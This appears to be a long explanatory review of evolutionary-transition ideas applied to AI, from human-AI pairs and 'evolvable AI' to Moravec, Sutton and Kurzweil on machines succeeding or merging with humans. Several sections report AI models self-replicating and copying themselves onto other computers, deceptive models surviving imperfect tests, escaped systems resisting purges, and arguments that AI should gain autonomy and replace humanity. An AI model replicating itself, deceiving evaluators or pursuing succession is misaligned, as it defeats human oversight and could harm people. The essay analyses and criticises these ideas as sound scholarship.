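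Even if the totals became equal, they would be a poor measure of evolutionary importance. The figure for DNA counts every copy. A human adult has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus, and nearly all of them contain the same 1.6 gigabytes, so by this method one adult holds almost 5 × 10²¹ bytes, about as much as all the world's digital storage in 2014. The amount of information also doesn't indicate what it can do. The fastest-growing bacterium known has a genome of about 1.25 megabytes, smaller than many phone photographs, yet in good conditions the cell can use it to make another bacterium in ten minutes. Gillings and colleagues count human culture as an earlier transition, although the largest item of culture in their comparison, an encyclopedia of 100 million words, takes up less space than one human genome.

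Another estimate concerns the rate at which information travels. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, calculated how much microbes communicate through chemical signals:

I = N × k × f × S

They took N as 7 × 10²⁹ microbes in biofilms, k as six neighbours for each microbe, f as the 0.4% that are signalling at any moment, and S as 10⁻⁴ bits per second between a pair. The product is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second. Internet traffic in 2017 was 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second and was growing by about 26% a year. At that rate, it would exceed the microbial total around 2113, ninety years after they wrote.

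Lingam and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough and that the values of f and S are poorly known. Some experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* found rates a hundred times higher than the one they used, which would delay the crossing by twenty years. The date is close to the one for storage, but this is weak confirmation because the quantities are different and both calculations assume about a century of unbroken exponential growth. They also estimate that all human conversation carries 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits per second, five trillion times less than the microbes, so human language would hardly matter if the volume of signals measured evolutionary importance.

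### People and AI as one individual

The narrower definition requires a new individual that evolves by natural selection. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for such evolution. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), their offspring must resemble them (heredity), and some of the differences must affect how many offspring they leave (differential reproduction).

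Rainey proposed that a person and an AI device could meet these conditions as a pair. Pairs already differ, because software adapts to its user. These differences may already affect reproduction, since phones influence people's health, travel and choice of partner. Pairs lack reliable heredity, but a law could supply it by requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to new devices for their children, so the AI would not have to reproduce by itself. The law would do for the pairs what the reeds do for the mats. Rainey expects that people and AI would then come to depend on each other so heavily that the law would no longer be necessary.

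He supports this with a laboratory experiment on two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. His colleagues put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 wells. Every two days they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture and used each to start two new ones. Selecting whole communities in this way kept them yellow after 35 rounds, even though the green strain grows slightly faster. In a control experiment that chose the wells at random, the green strain took over completely.

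The experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. It also eliminated half the communities in every round, and AI devices are unlikely to have nearly that much influence on who has children. A company can also send the same software update to millions of phones at once, and if a child's assistant is as much like the neighbours' as like the parents', selection has little heredity to act on. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups would interfere with what passes from parent to child. This would be alarming, but it would also make all the pairs alike, which would stop them from evolving as he describes.

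Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and the biologist Michael Hochberg more cautiously describe the idea as a speculative question about what growing interdependence might lead to.

People and AI can also think together without becoming an individual of this kind. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place natural, artificial and mixed systems on the same maps by features such as how they compute and develop. They find clusters separated by large empty regions, and consider mixed systems a promising way to explore what biological evolution never produced. One of their examples is a slime mould that finds short paths between food sources in an experimenter's maze. The mould's growth and the maze's walls jointly produce the solution, but the mould does not pass the maze on when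 it reproduces. They suggest the word "humanbot" for a person closely coupled to an AI system, and note that the two remain distinct agents.

At present, AI systems mostly depend on people, rather than the reverse. They need people to build the chips and run the power stations, but people can have children without AI. Gillings and colleagues mention that a third of American marriages began online, but those couples could still have children if every dating site closed.

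### AI systems on their own

AI systems might instead evolve separately from people. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, that current research is moving in this direction and could lead to a "Life 2.0". Lewontin's conditions are one way to check how far the research has got.

AI systems vary. Developers retrain models for special purposes and try thousands of different instructions, and some now automate the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the examples in *Evolvable AI*, picks a coding program from an archive, has a language model write an altered version, and tests the result on programming problems. Unlike genetic mutations, these alterations are not random, but natural selection does not require randomness and can work faster when changes are guided.

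AI models also have heredity, at least within a family. A copied model is identical to the original, and a retrained version keeps most of what the original had learned. The link is looser when a company trains its next model from scratch. Data, code and the staff's experience then pass into the new model, as an aircraft maker's experience passes into its next aircraft.

AI models also reproduce at different rates, because companies run more copies of the ones customers prefer. Today's AI systems therefore meet all three conditions in a minimal sense, as garden roses do, but for the most part neither can reproduce unless people allow it.

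In *Reply to Boudry*, an answer to one of their critics, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite two experimental papers: one from 2025 in which AI systems replicated without an explicit instruction to do so, and one from 2026 in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They grant that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

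To persist after an escape, a model's copies would have to keep finding computers and electricity faster than the owners could delete them. If each copy left 0.9 successors on average, 1,000 copies would dwindle to about 5 after fifty rounds, whereas with 1.1 successors each they would grow to more than 117,000. An experiment in which a model copies itself shows only that the average can be above zero, not that it would exceed one while people are trying to remove the copies.

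Programs much simpler than large language models evolve without anyone choosing among them. In Tierra, a simulated world, short programs compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved that exploit the others. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studies self-replication that emerges without being programmed. Such work supports the principle that evolution does not need cells. But these programs are tiny and researchers provide their hardware, while somebody has to pay for the expensive chips that a large language model needs.

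### Breeding and wild selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favour AIs at people's expense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered him in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems evolve but regard the process as domestication. In the wild, traits spread if they help an animal to survive and breed, but farmers and dog owners decide which animals breed, and they have mostly chosen tame ones. AI companies choose in much the same way, and customers want software that is helpful and obedient.

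Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies the same point to the examples in *Evolvable AI*. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects programs by testing them on coding problems that people wrote, and none of its programs reproduces outside the laboratory. This is a good objection to the idea that evolution by itself must make AI selfish. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between the two cases, which they call the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario, but they disagree with Boudry about how safe breeding is.

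One reason they give is that farmers selected for traits such as milk and coat colour, which do not help a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people or evading their control. Boudry replied that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so its record is a poor guide to programs that can use the internet and run other software.

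Breeders also have to recognise what they are selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that developers judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. A system that does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, but it will fail about ten times a day if customers give it a million tasks daily. In computer simulations of selection by imperfect tests, Eicher (2026) found that deceptive beliefs could become fixed in a population of models even when the correlation between test accuracy and true value was as high as 0.8. Deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved and the tests adapted while the models continued to mutate. These simulations don't show how often this happens in real companies, but they show that human control over copying does not guarantee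 the traits people want.

Competition also limits the breeders' freedom. Suppose ten firms sell AI agents, and agents with wide powers and few checks do the work more cheaply. A firm that insists on more checks may lose its customers to the other nine and go out of business. Agents with few checks therefore spread, even if every firm would prefer a world with more checks. *Evolvable AI* adds that people who download a model can select for different traits than its developer did, such as holding users' attention or getting past filters.

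Boudry does not think this turns breeding into wild selection. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs into many varieties, not a single aggressive type. If a company breeds an addictive AI, he blames the company's pursuit of profit, as he would with cigarettes. He also cites evidence that firms compete to make their models better behaved and that newer models score higher on tests of this. He is right that the cause matters, because governments can change what companies find profitable but can't change what helps bacteria spread. But an addictive product is no less harmful because somebody bred it, and the higher scores come from the kind of imperfect test that Eicher's simulation is about.

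The two sides are closer on what would happen if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. Boudry expects this to happen at some point, by accident or through malice, and agrees that the escaped systems would be hard to eliminate. Repeated purges could select for resistant systems, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each purge removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of copies of a resistant variant, and the survivors of both kinds then multiply equally fast. The variant becomes ten times more common relative to the others with every purge, so if it started as one copy in a million, it would be as common as the rest after six purges.

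Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt the others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less confident. They think replicating systems would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on their paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The systems would not have to be very intelligent, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the mammals it infects. Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, which would be difficult to achieve with models that anyone can already download.

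Both sides want rules against AI systems that replicate on their own, but regulators would need to know when a system is close enough to doing so for the rules to be needed. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeding and an open ecosystem will be hard to enforce until someone defines it with measurable thresholds. They propose adding an evolvability assessment to existing checks on AI systems, covering both the model and the software around it.

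## The view that machines will succeed humans

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete control over how AI systems reproduce. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected people to lose that control in the long run, and he welcomed the result. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw the outcome that believers in succession expect, a world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" had taken its place.

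### The genetic takeover

*Human Culture* (Moravec, 1987), a paper for a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, described culture as "a genetic takeover underway". Moravec developed the argument, which has three steps, in *Mind Children* and shortened it for *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book.

1. Most of what people know and do now reaches them through culture. Human DNA holds about a billion bits that evolution selected over some three billion years. Nervous systems that can learn record new discoveries without growing a new body for each experiment, and language lets one person hand a discovery to another.
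2. Machines do a growing share of the work that keeps culture going. In 1988 culture still depended "utterly on biological human beings", but machines played a larger part in maintaining it every year.
3. Machines will eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

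The claim about culture is well supported. A baby born 40,000 years ago had much the same genes as one born today, and could presumably have learned to read and drive if a Manhattan family had raised it. In his later book *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) set a stone axe beside a microchip and remarked that culture had changed much too fast for human biology to keep up.

Moravec's conclusion requires machines that can do every essential task, including mining, chip-making and repair. If machines did 99% of these tasks and only people could do the rest, culture would still end with the last person. The machines' growing share of the work does not show that they will eventually be able to do all of it. A printing press copies more text in a day than a scribe does in a year, but presses brought culture no closer to surviving without people, who still had to write and read the books.

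The phrase "genetic takeover" comes from the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who published *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* in 1982. He thought that DNA and RNA were too complicated to have been the first genes, and proposed that clay crystals came before them. A crystal grows in layers, and an irregularity in one layer can carry over into the next. When the crystal breaks, each piece keeps the pattern and grows again. Patterns that helped clay grow or spread would have become more common, as successful genes do. Some clays might have done better because they helped form organic molecules on their surfaces. In this account, one kind of organic molecule began to copy itself, proved more versatile than the clay, and eventually no longer needed it.

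Culture resembles those organic molecules in that it began by helping the genes, since people who could learn to make fire and tools presumably raised more children, and has since become a store of information that changes much faster than genes do. But chemists have not shown that clay crystals can evolve as Cairns-Smith proposed, so Moravec's precedent is itself a hypothesis. In Moravec's story, culture replaces genes as the main store of information, and then machines replace brains as the carriers of culture, a second change that the clay story lacks. The clay story is also bleaker, because nothing of the clay survives in living cells, whereas Moravec expected robots to inherit what people had learned.

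Some researchers doubt that culture can ever escape the control of genes. *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, a blog post on cultural evolution, discusses a paper that used the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population, and concluded that culture cannot. One possible reason is that genes build the brains that decide which customs to copy. If a custom of lifelong celibacy began to spread, people with genes that made them less willing to adopt it would leave more descendants, and resistance to the custom would grow over many generations.

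This is a good reason to doubt that culture in human heads can stray far from what genes favour, but it doesn't apply to culture in machines, which have no genes to constrain it. Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, expects engineers to replace living bodies as well as genes, because there is no reason to think that the twenty amino acids from which cells build proteins are the best possible materials. The genetic takeover argument therefore depends on the claim that machines will be able to look after themselves.

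### Competition, pensions and space

Machines that do not need people will not necessarily get rid of them. Most bacteria do not need animals, yet animals have lived among them for more than half a billion years. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec gave economic competition as a further reason to expect displacement.

Robots that work better and more cheaply than people let their owners cut prices, so firms that keep human workers lose customers. The workers move into services, and eventually nearly everyone earns a living by amusing other people while robots grow the food and make the goods. But service workers can earn only if their customers have money, and many of those customers lost their farm and factory wages to robots, which don't buy services. Money collects in the robot industries, and in the extreme case warehouses fill up with essential goods that nobody can pay for.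 Moravec did not think genetic engineering would make people competitive again. He wrote in *After Life* that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and protein works only in a narrow range of temperatures.

He also gave the main reply to this argument. Owners would still receive their profits, but people without shares would have no such protection. He expected the majority to refuse to live under a class of idle hereditary capitalists and to vote for taxes on the robot companies. The American social security system already transfers money from workers to pensioners. Congress could fund it from corporate taxes and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. Going from 65 to zero in fifty years would require a cut of about sixteen months each year.

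The law would require the companies to keep paying. Robots would have no vote. Programmers would build human rights, limits on company size and the rest of corporate law into each company's basic motives, so that it would not want to cheat, and law-abiding companies would act together against any that broke the law. Companies would also depend on human customers for their income. People could turn themselves into robots, but they would have to give up their legal status as humans, take a severance payment and leave Earth.

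The journalist Charles Platt visited Moravec for *Wired* magazine in 1995 and pointed out that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first. Platt's *Superhumanism* reports that Moravec agreed the system was unstable. Moravec said that everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

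Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought high taxes and safety rules on Earth would push companies to do their riskier research in space, where robots could live on sunlight and asteroid minerals. If one of these companies went bankrupt, its research station would no longer have customers or taxes, and nobody would stop it from rewriting its own rules. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Such machines would compete for matter and energy, outgrow the machines on Earth and eventually want the planet. He told Platt that humanity would not last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

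Compound growth makes this more plausible than it sounds. If the space economy starts at 1% of the size of Earth's and grows by 10% a year while Earth's grows by 3%, it catches up in 70 years and is seven times as large after a century. But people do not become poorer merely because somebody else becomes richer. They would be in danger only if the machines could take what they own, so the argument from competition depends on whether anyone could enforce property law against machines far richer and cleverer than the owners. The same doubt applies on Earth, since in Moravec's scheme machines would do the policing as well as the work, and voters would keep their power only as long as the machines followed the rules built into them. Governments could require space stations to depend on parts from Earth, but the requirement would fail if a single country refused to impose it.

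### Other routes to succession

Robert Jastrow, the American physicist who founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had reached a similar conclusion in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) by comparing rates of evolution. The human brain had stopped growing long ago, while computers improved greatly every few years, so he expected the next form of intelligent life on Earth to be made of silicon. But brain size is a poor guide to what people can do. Farming, writing and science all appeared after the brain had stopped growing, which supports Moravec's emphasis on culture.

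In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed that medicine had raised the average human lifespan but not the maximum, which stayed near 115 years. Surgeons already replaced worn-out organs, and he expected them eventually to replace every part of the body. He thought people would then want better brains too. In the experiments he cited, nobody learned more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, someone studying twelve hours a day would need four years to memorise Shakespeare and would store only about three billion bits in a century. An artificial brain might think a million times faster, so that half a minute would feel like a year.

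Minsky concluded that people would turn themselves into machines one part at a time, and he saw no sense in talking of "us" and "them". He wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". Machines could succeed humans this way without outcompeting them, but only if everyone wanted the replacement parts. When Minsky presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think that human lives were already long enough, which worried him. Their response is also evidence against his forecast, since people who don't want to live for five hundred years have little reason to replace their brains, and they might go on having ordinary children alongside the machines.

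The AI researcher Hugo de Garis was much less cheerful. In *The 21st Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) called a machine with vastly superhuman intelligence an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He worried about artilects that redesign themselves. Such a machine can use its higher goals to judge a change to one of its parts, but it has nothing by which to judge a change to its highest goals. De Garis thought survival might be the only remaining test, as it is for living things. The machine's changes would then be partly random, and it could lose its sympathy for people. An artilect short of materials might kill people with as little concern as people have when they kill mosquitoes.

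Moravec expected advanced machines to be more careful, keeping a constitution of basic principles that they rarely altered. He thought they would value a reputation for decency because they would deal with one another for a very long time. But he also expected selection to change these constitutions gradually, so he and de Garis disagreed mainly about how fast machines' principles would change. De Garis defined artilects to exclude obedient machines. His argument therefore describes what could happen if people build machines that freely rewrite their own goals, but gives no reason why people must build such machines.

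He predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate the politics of the twenty-first century. "Cosmists" would want to let them evolve, and "Terras" would want humans to remain the dominant species. He expected a bitter conflict between the two groups, possibly a war. One way to avoid this would be to send the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines there, but the artilects might come back. Moravec's plan to banish converted humans into space has the same flaw.

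The historian of astronomy Steven Dick suggests in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that intelligence elsewhere in the universe may already have passed from biological beings to machines they built. If so, succession on Earth would not be unusual. But astronomers have not found another civilisation, so this possibility is not evidence that machines will succeed humans.

### Prediction, inevitability and approval

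Writers on succession often conflate the prediction that it will happen, the belief that nobody can stop it, and approval of the outcome. A doctor can predict a patient's death and know that no treatment will prevent it without thinking it a good thing. Someone could also approve of succession but fear that governments will prevent it.

The best-known defender of all three today is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

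| Writer | Will succession happen? | Could people stop it? | Would it be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jastrow | Yes | He treated it as natural evolution | He was hopeful |
| Moravec | Probably | Hardly, but they can shape it | Yes |
| Minsky | Yes, as people replace their own parts | He made no claim | Yes |
| de Garis in 1989 | Possibly | Perhaps, with a worldwide ban | He left it open |
| Sutton | Yes, by machines or augmented humans | No | Yes |

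Moravec told Platt that his picture of the future was at least 50% probable, which is well short of certainty. He also compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and said that most people would starve if anyone tried to reverse the growth of technology. But if the laws that people write for robots are the most important thing humanity will ever do, people must have more influence than his comparison implies.

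De Garis doubted, for political reasons, that people would stop in time. No world government existed to enforce a ban, and he did not expect a strong one within 20 to 50 years. Each military power would argue that it had to build artilects in case its rivals built them first. But he thought a limited world government might be possible within a generation, so he regarded the outcome as likely but not fixed.

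Sutton goes further. At a panel discussion in 2023, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI might one day be desirable and even necessary. In a talk at the National University of Singapore he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe", as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports, and its outcome an "unalloyed good". He gave his reasons for thinking it inevitable to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

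- No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if each of these four claims were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be only about 66%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, Sutton would have to be almost 99% sure of each claim. The claim about disagreement is also too weak for the argument. Governments that agreed on very little else phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A common interest in avoiding one danger was enough, without a common view of how to run the world. Agreement on AI would be harder, because a country might lose far more by giving up AI than by replacing those chemicals.

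Sutton's claim that greater intelligence brings power is doubtful within one species, since the cleverest people seldom rule, but more plausible between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet they survive largely where people let them. However, humans gained their power by pursuing their own interests, and Moravec thought engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. Sutton does not explain why such robots would end up in control. His conclusion also covers augmented humans, so all four of his claims could be true in a future where people with artificial aids still run the world.

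In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe a similar sense of inevitability in the AI industry, where each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops. They also cite Gabor's law, which says that people eventually do everything that technology makes possible. There have been exceptions, such as when the United States studied and tested the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, then dropped the idea. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane themselves conclude that expert forecasts are not enough to prove a trajectory inevitable, because laws and social pressures also affect what gets built.

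Sutton's technical forecast depends on unfinished research. He has called large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a dead end on the way to superintelligence. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said only that people would have to see whether an opposing approach eventually replaced language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He proposed a design that would keep learning after its release and set problems for itself, as a baby does with toys. He admitted that reliable learning of this kind, which the field had needed for forty years, did not yet exist. This gap does little to weaken a claim about the next few centuries, which requires only that some route to superintelligence succeed, but it leaves the timing open.

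Sutton bases his approval on a view of cosmic history. He told Patel that dust gave rise to stars, their planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas machines that understand their own design could improve it deliberately. Sutton celebrates this change from replication to design, while in Moravec's takeover one replicator replaces another. Sutton thinks people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

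Patel accepted the four claims but did not share the pride. He said that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them merely because of kinship. He added that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring. Sutton replied that humanity's record was poor, that most people have little influence on the world anyway, and that they should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. Patel's point still holds, because a poor record is a reason to want improvement but does not show that any particular successor would be better.

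Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable. If nobody can stop succession, people who object will live through it anyway. Moravec's view has the same difficulty. He told Platt that people would freely choose to buy robots in shops, starting with one that cleaned the house. When Platt asked about people who wanted no part in this progress, Moravec answered that they would "get used to it".

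### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to the whole programme. He had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936 and became famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Platt reports that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum explained the comparison in an interview that first appeared in German in 2000, and in English in Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*.

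He saw little point in arguing about whether such robots were possible. He thought they would arrive many generations later, if ever, but the belief that a human being is nothing more than an information-processing machine was already spreading. He pointed out that the Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin before murdering them, which had made the murders seem acceptable. He feared that talk of people as machines would likewise destroy respect for them and make the end of humanity seem bearable. Because he feared the effects of the idea itself, his objection would stand even if the forecast failed. He also saw in both Nazism and Moravec's book a fantasy of a perfect new man.

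Moravec disagreed with critics who spoke of humanity's demise. "The robots will be a continuation of us", he told Platt, and would no more end humanity than a new generation of children does. He added that an asteroid, an incurable disease or a change in the sun would sooner or later threaten any species that stayed as it was. His argument addresses the future that critics feared, but leaves open whether a robot could continue humanity as a child does. It does not address Weizenbaum's worry about how people treat one another in the meantime.

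The comparison with *Mein Kampf* is obviously unfair in one respect, since Hitler singled out particular groups for hatred, while Moravec wanted to pay everyone on Earth a pension for life. There is also little evidence that machine metaphors lead to cruelty. Doctors describe the heart as a pump without caring less about their patients, and Weizenbaum accepted that such comparisons were useful as long as nobody claimed they were complete.

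His claim that the end of humanity can come to seem bearable has better support. Moravec asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and said that people had already played out most of the interesting stories. Someone who thinks this has less reason to protect the species, which matters more if that person also builds the machines.

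## The view that humans will merge with machines

Moravec thought that people who turned themselves into robots should have to leave Earth. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to make a similar change gradually and on Earth, connecting their brains to computers until the two work as one mind. Other writers expect all of humanity and its computers to join into a single organism.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

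In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil forecast that machines far more intelligent than people would appear in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described how closely people would become connected with them. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) placed both ideas in a history of the universe divided into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information. Kurzweil restated this history in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

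| Epoch | What holds the information | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve activity | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger | Brains and machines together | Intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
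| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | |

Kurzweil places the present in the fourth epoch. He attributes each step to "indirection", meaning that each epoch uses the information processing of the one before to create a new kind. Carbon atoms can bond in four directions, so they form molecules complex enough to carry a genetic code. DNA keeps a record of which evolutionary experiments worked, and it eventually produced animals with brains. A brain can test a plan in imagination, whereas evolution can test a design only through the survival of real animals. Humans also had thumbs to carry out their plans, and they built machines that process information outside the body.

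Each kind of processing improves faster than the last. By Kurzweil's figures, the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, or roughly 1.2% of a human brain. He says computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, which means it grows by 1.2% in just over a week. He grants that neither brain size nor computer capacity determines intelligence by itself. He also charts milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, though the chart's value depends on how he chose them.

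In every completed epoch, the older store of information survived inside the newer one because the newer one could not work without it. DNA is made of atoms, and brains are made of cells that read DNA. By analogy, humans would survive inside the fifth epoch for as long as machines needed them. But computers contain no living tissue, and Moravec expected them eventually to build one another.

Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machines because biological intelligence hardly changes from one century to the next, so those who want to keep up will have to add to it. In 2005 he imagined billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries, exchanging signals with neurons. In 2024 he described linking the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to cloud computers that would act as extra layers and allow more abstract thought. He told Big Think, an online magazine, that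 merging requires machine intelligence equal to ours and the nanotechnology to put it inside bodies and brains. He also said that his phone was already almost a part of him.

Even if people want to merge with machines to keep up with them, machines may surpass people before there is a safe way to merge. Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach the human level in 2029 and that the link to the neocortex will follow in the 2030s. Machines as capable as people would therefore exist for some years before people could connect to them. If Good's intelligence explosion began in those years, the machines would no longer be near the human level by the time the link was ready.

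### Metasystem transitions and the global brain

In Kurzweil's version, people merge with machines individually. The idea of a collective merger goes back to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who moved to the United States in 1977 and published *The Phenomenon of Science* there that year. He described evolution, from the first reflexes to human culture, as a chain of metasystem transitions. In each transition, similar systems come under a new, shared level of control and form a higher-level system. Turchin focused on how systems are controlled, whereas Maynard Smith and Szathmáry focused on how living things pass on information and which units reproduce.

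New control has to overcome a problem central to Stewart's (2019) *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*. Free riders, which take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, tend to do better than contributors. Stewart's solution is "management", by which he means any process with the power to reward contributors and restrain free riders. His examples include RNA in the first cells, which supported useful reactions and suppressed wasteful ones, and a company that pays good workers and dismisses bad ones. He also lists the joining of tribes into kingdoms.

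Suppose ten villages share a river and could dig a canal. Each village that helps gives up labour worth 10 sacks of grain and adds 3 sacks to the harvest of every village, including its own. If all ten dig, each gains 30 sacks and gives up 10, so it ends up 20 ahead. But a village that stays at home while the other nine dig gains 27 sacks and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, each village is 7 sacks better off if it stays at home, so nobody digs.

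Then a chief becomes strong enough to fine idle villages 8 sacks. If the others are digging, staying at home now brings 19 sacks and digging brings 20, so the villages build the canal. With reliable water they grow in number, and some specialise in pottery or metalwork. Turchin thought that in every transition, once a controller exists, the units beneath it multiply and diversify. He called this the law of the branching growth of the penultimate level. Finally the kingdom acts as a unit. It stores grain for bad years and raises an army, and well-managed kingdoms conquer badly managed ones. The villages survive, but they no longer decide whether to dig.

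The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expects the next transition to join people and their computers. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Future of Humanity*, written in the 1990s, he and Cliff Joslyn predict a social superorganism with a "global brain" of superhuman intelligence. They interpret the current explosion of knowledge as the branching growth that comes with a new level of control. In *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, Lombardo goes further and treats such a "World Brain" as a possible starting point for a cosmic mind.

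Heylighen and Joslyn warn against naive extrapolation because evolution creates new levels with new laws. The warning also applies to their own forecast, because knowledge could grow just as fast if no new level were forming. Stewart asks anyone who extrapolates a trend to identify a cause that will keep operating and to make predictions that could fail. He thinks selection will not carry evolution further along its path unless people act deliberately. This seems right for a single organism covering the Earth, because it would have no rivals, and kingdoms improved partly because they had them.

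Fast communication would not be enough to show that a global brain had formed. The ten villages could have shouted across the river all day without digging anything. Better evidence would be a worldwide system that

- makes it worthwhile for people, companies and governments to bear costs for the good of the whole;
- detects a new threat and coordinates a response that no single government or company directs;
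- responds better when a similar threat returns, even after the people involved have changed.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial test. In January 2020 scientists in China published the genome of the new virus, and laboratories around the world soon began designing vaccines from it. Governments then competed for masks and doses. Information spread quickly across the planet, but no shared authority decided how to use it.

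The forecast also includes "cybernetic immortality" for individuals, which fits badly with the idea of a superorganism. A human body discards billions of cells every day and is healthier for it. If people became the cells of a superorganism, it would have reason to keep them only while they were useful.

### What brain implants can do

Kurzweil's version needs a physical link between brains and computers, and simple links already exist. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) record brain activity and turn it into commands for a machine, and some also send signals back to the brain. Elon Musk founded the best-known BCI company, Neuralink, in 2016. He believes that humans and machines will become one, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh.

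Very few people have such an implant. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another, with broader criteria, that found 214 patients. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* counts 80 users of implants for people who have lost movement or speech. These totals overlap, so they cannot be added together. In November 2026 Neuralink reported that it had more than 30 participants and that American regulators had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

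The users are mostly people with severe paralysis. They have moved cursors, typed, controlled robotic arms and produced speech through a computer. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials of device control and of decoding words, and an upcoming one on restoring vision. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* draws on work with three people up to November 2025. Xing and colleagues describe a woman who spent almost seven years using an implant at home that was developed in Utrecht. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation.

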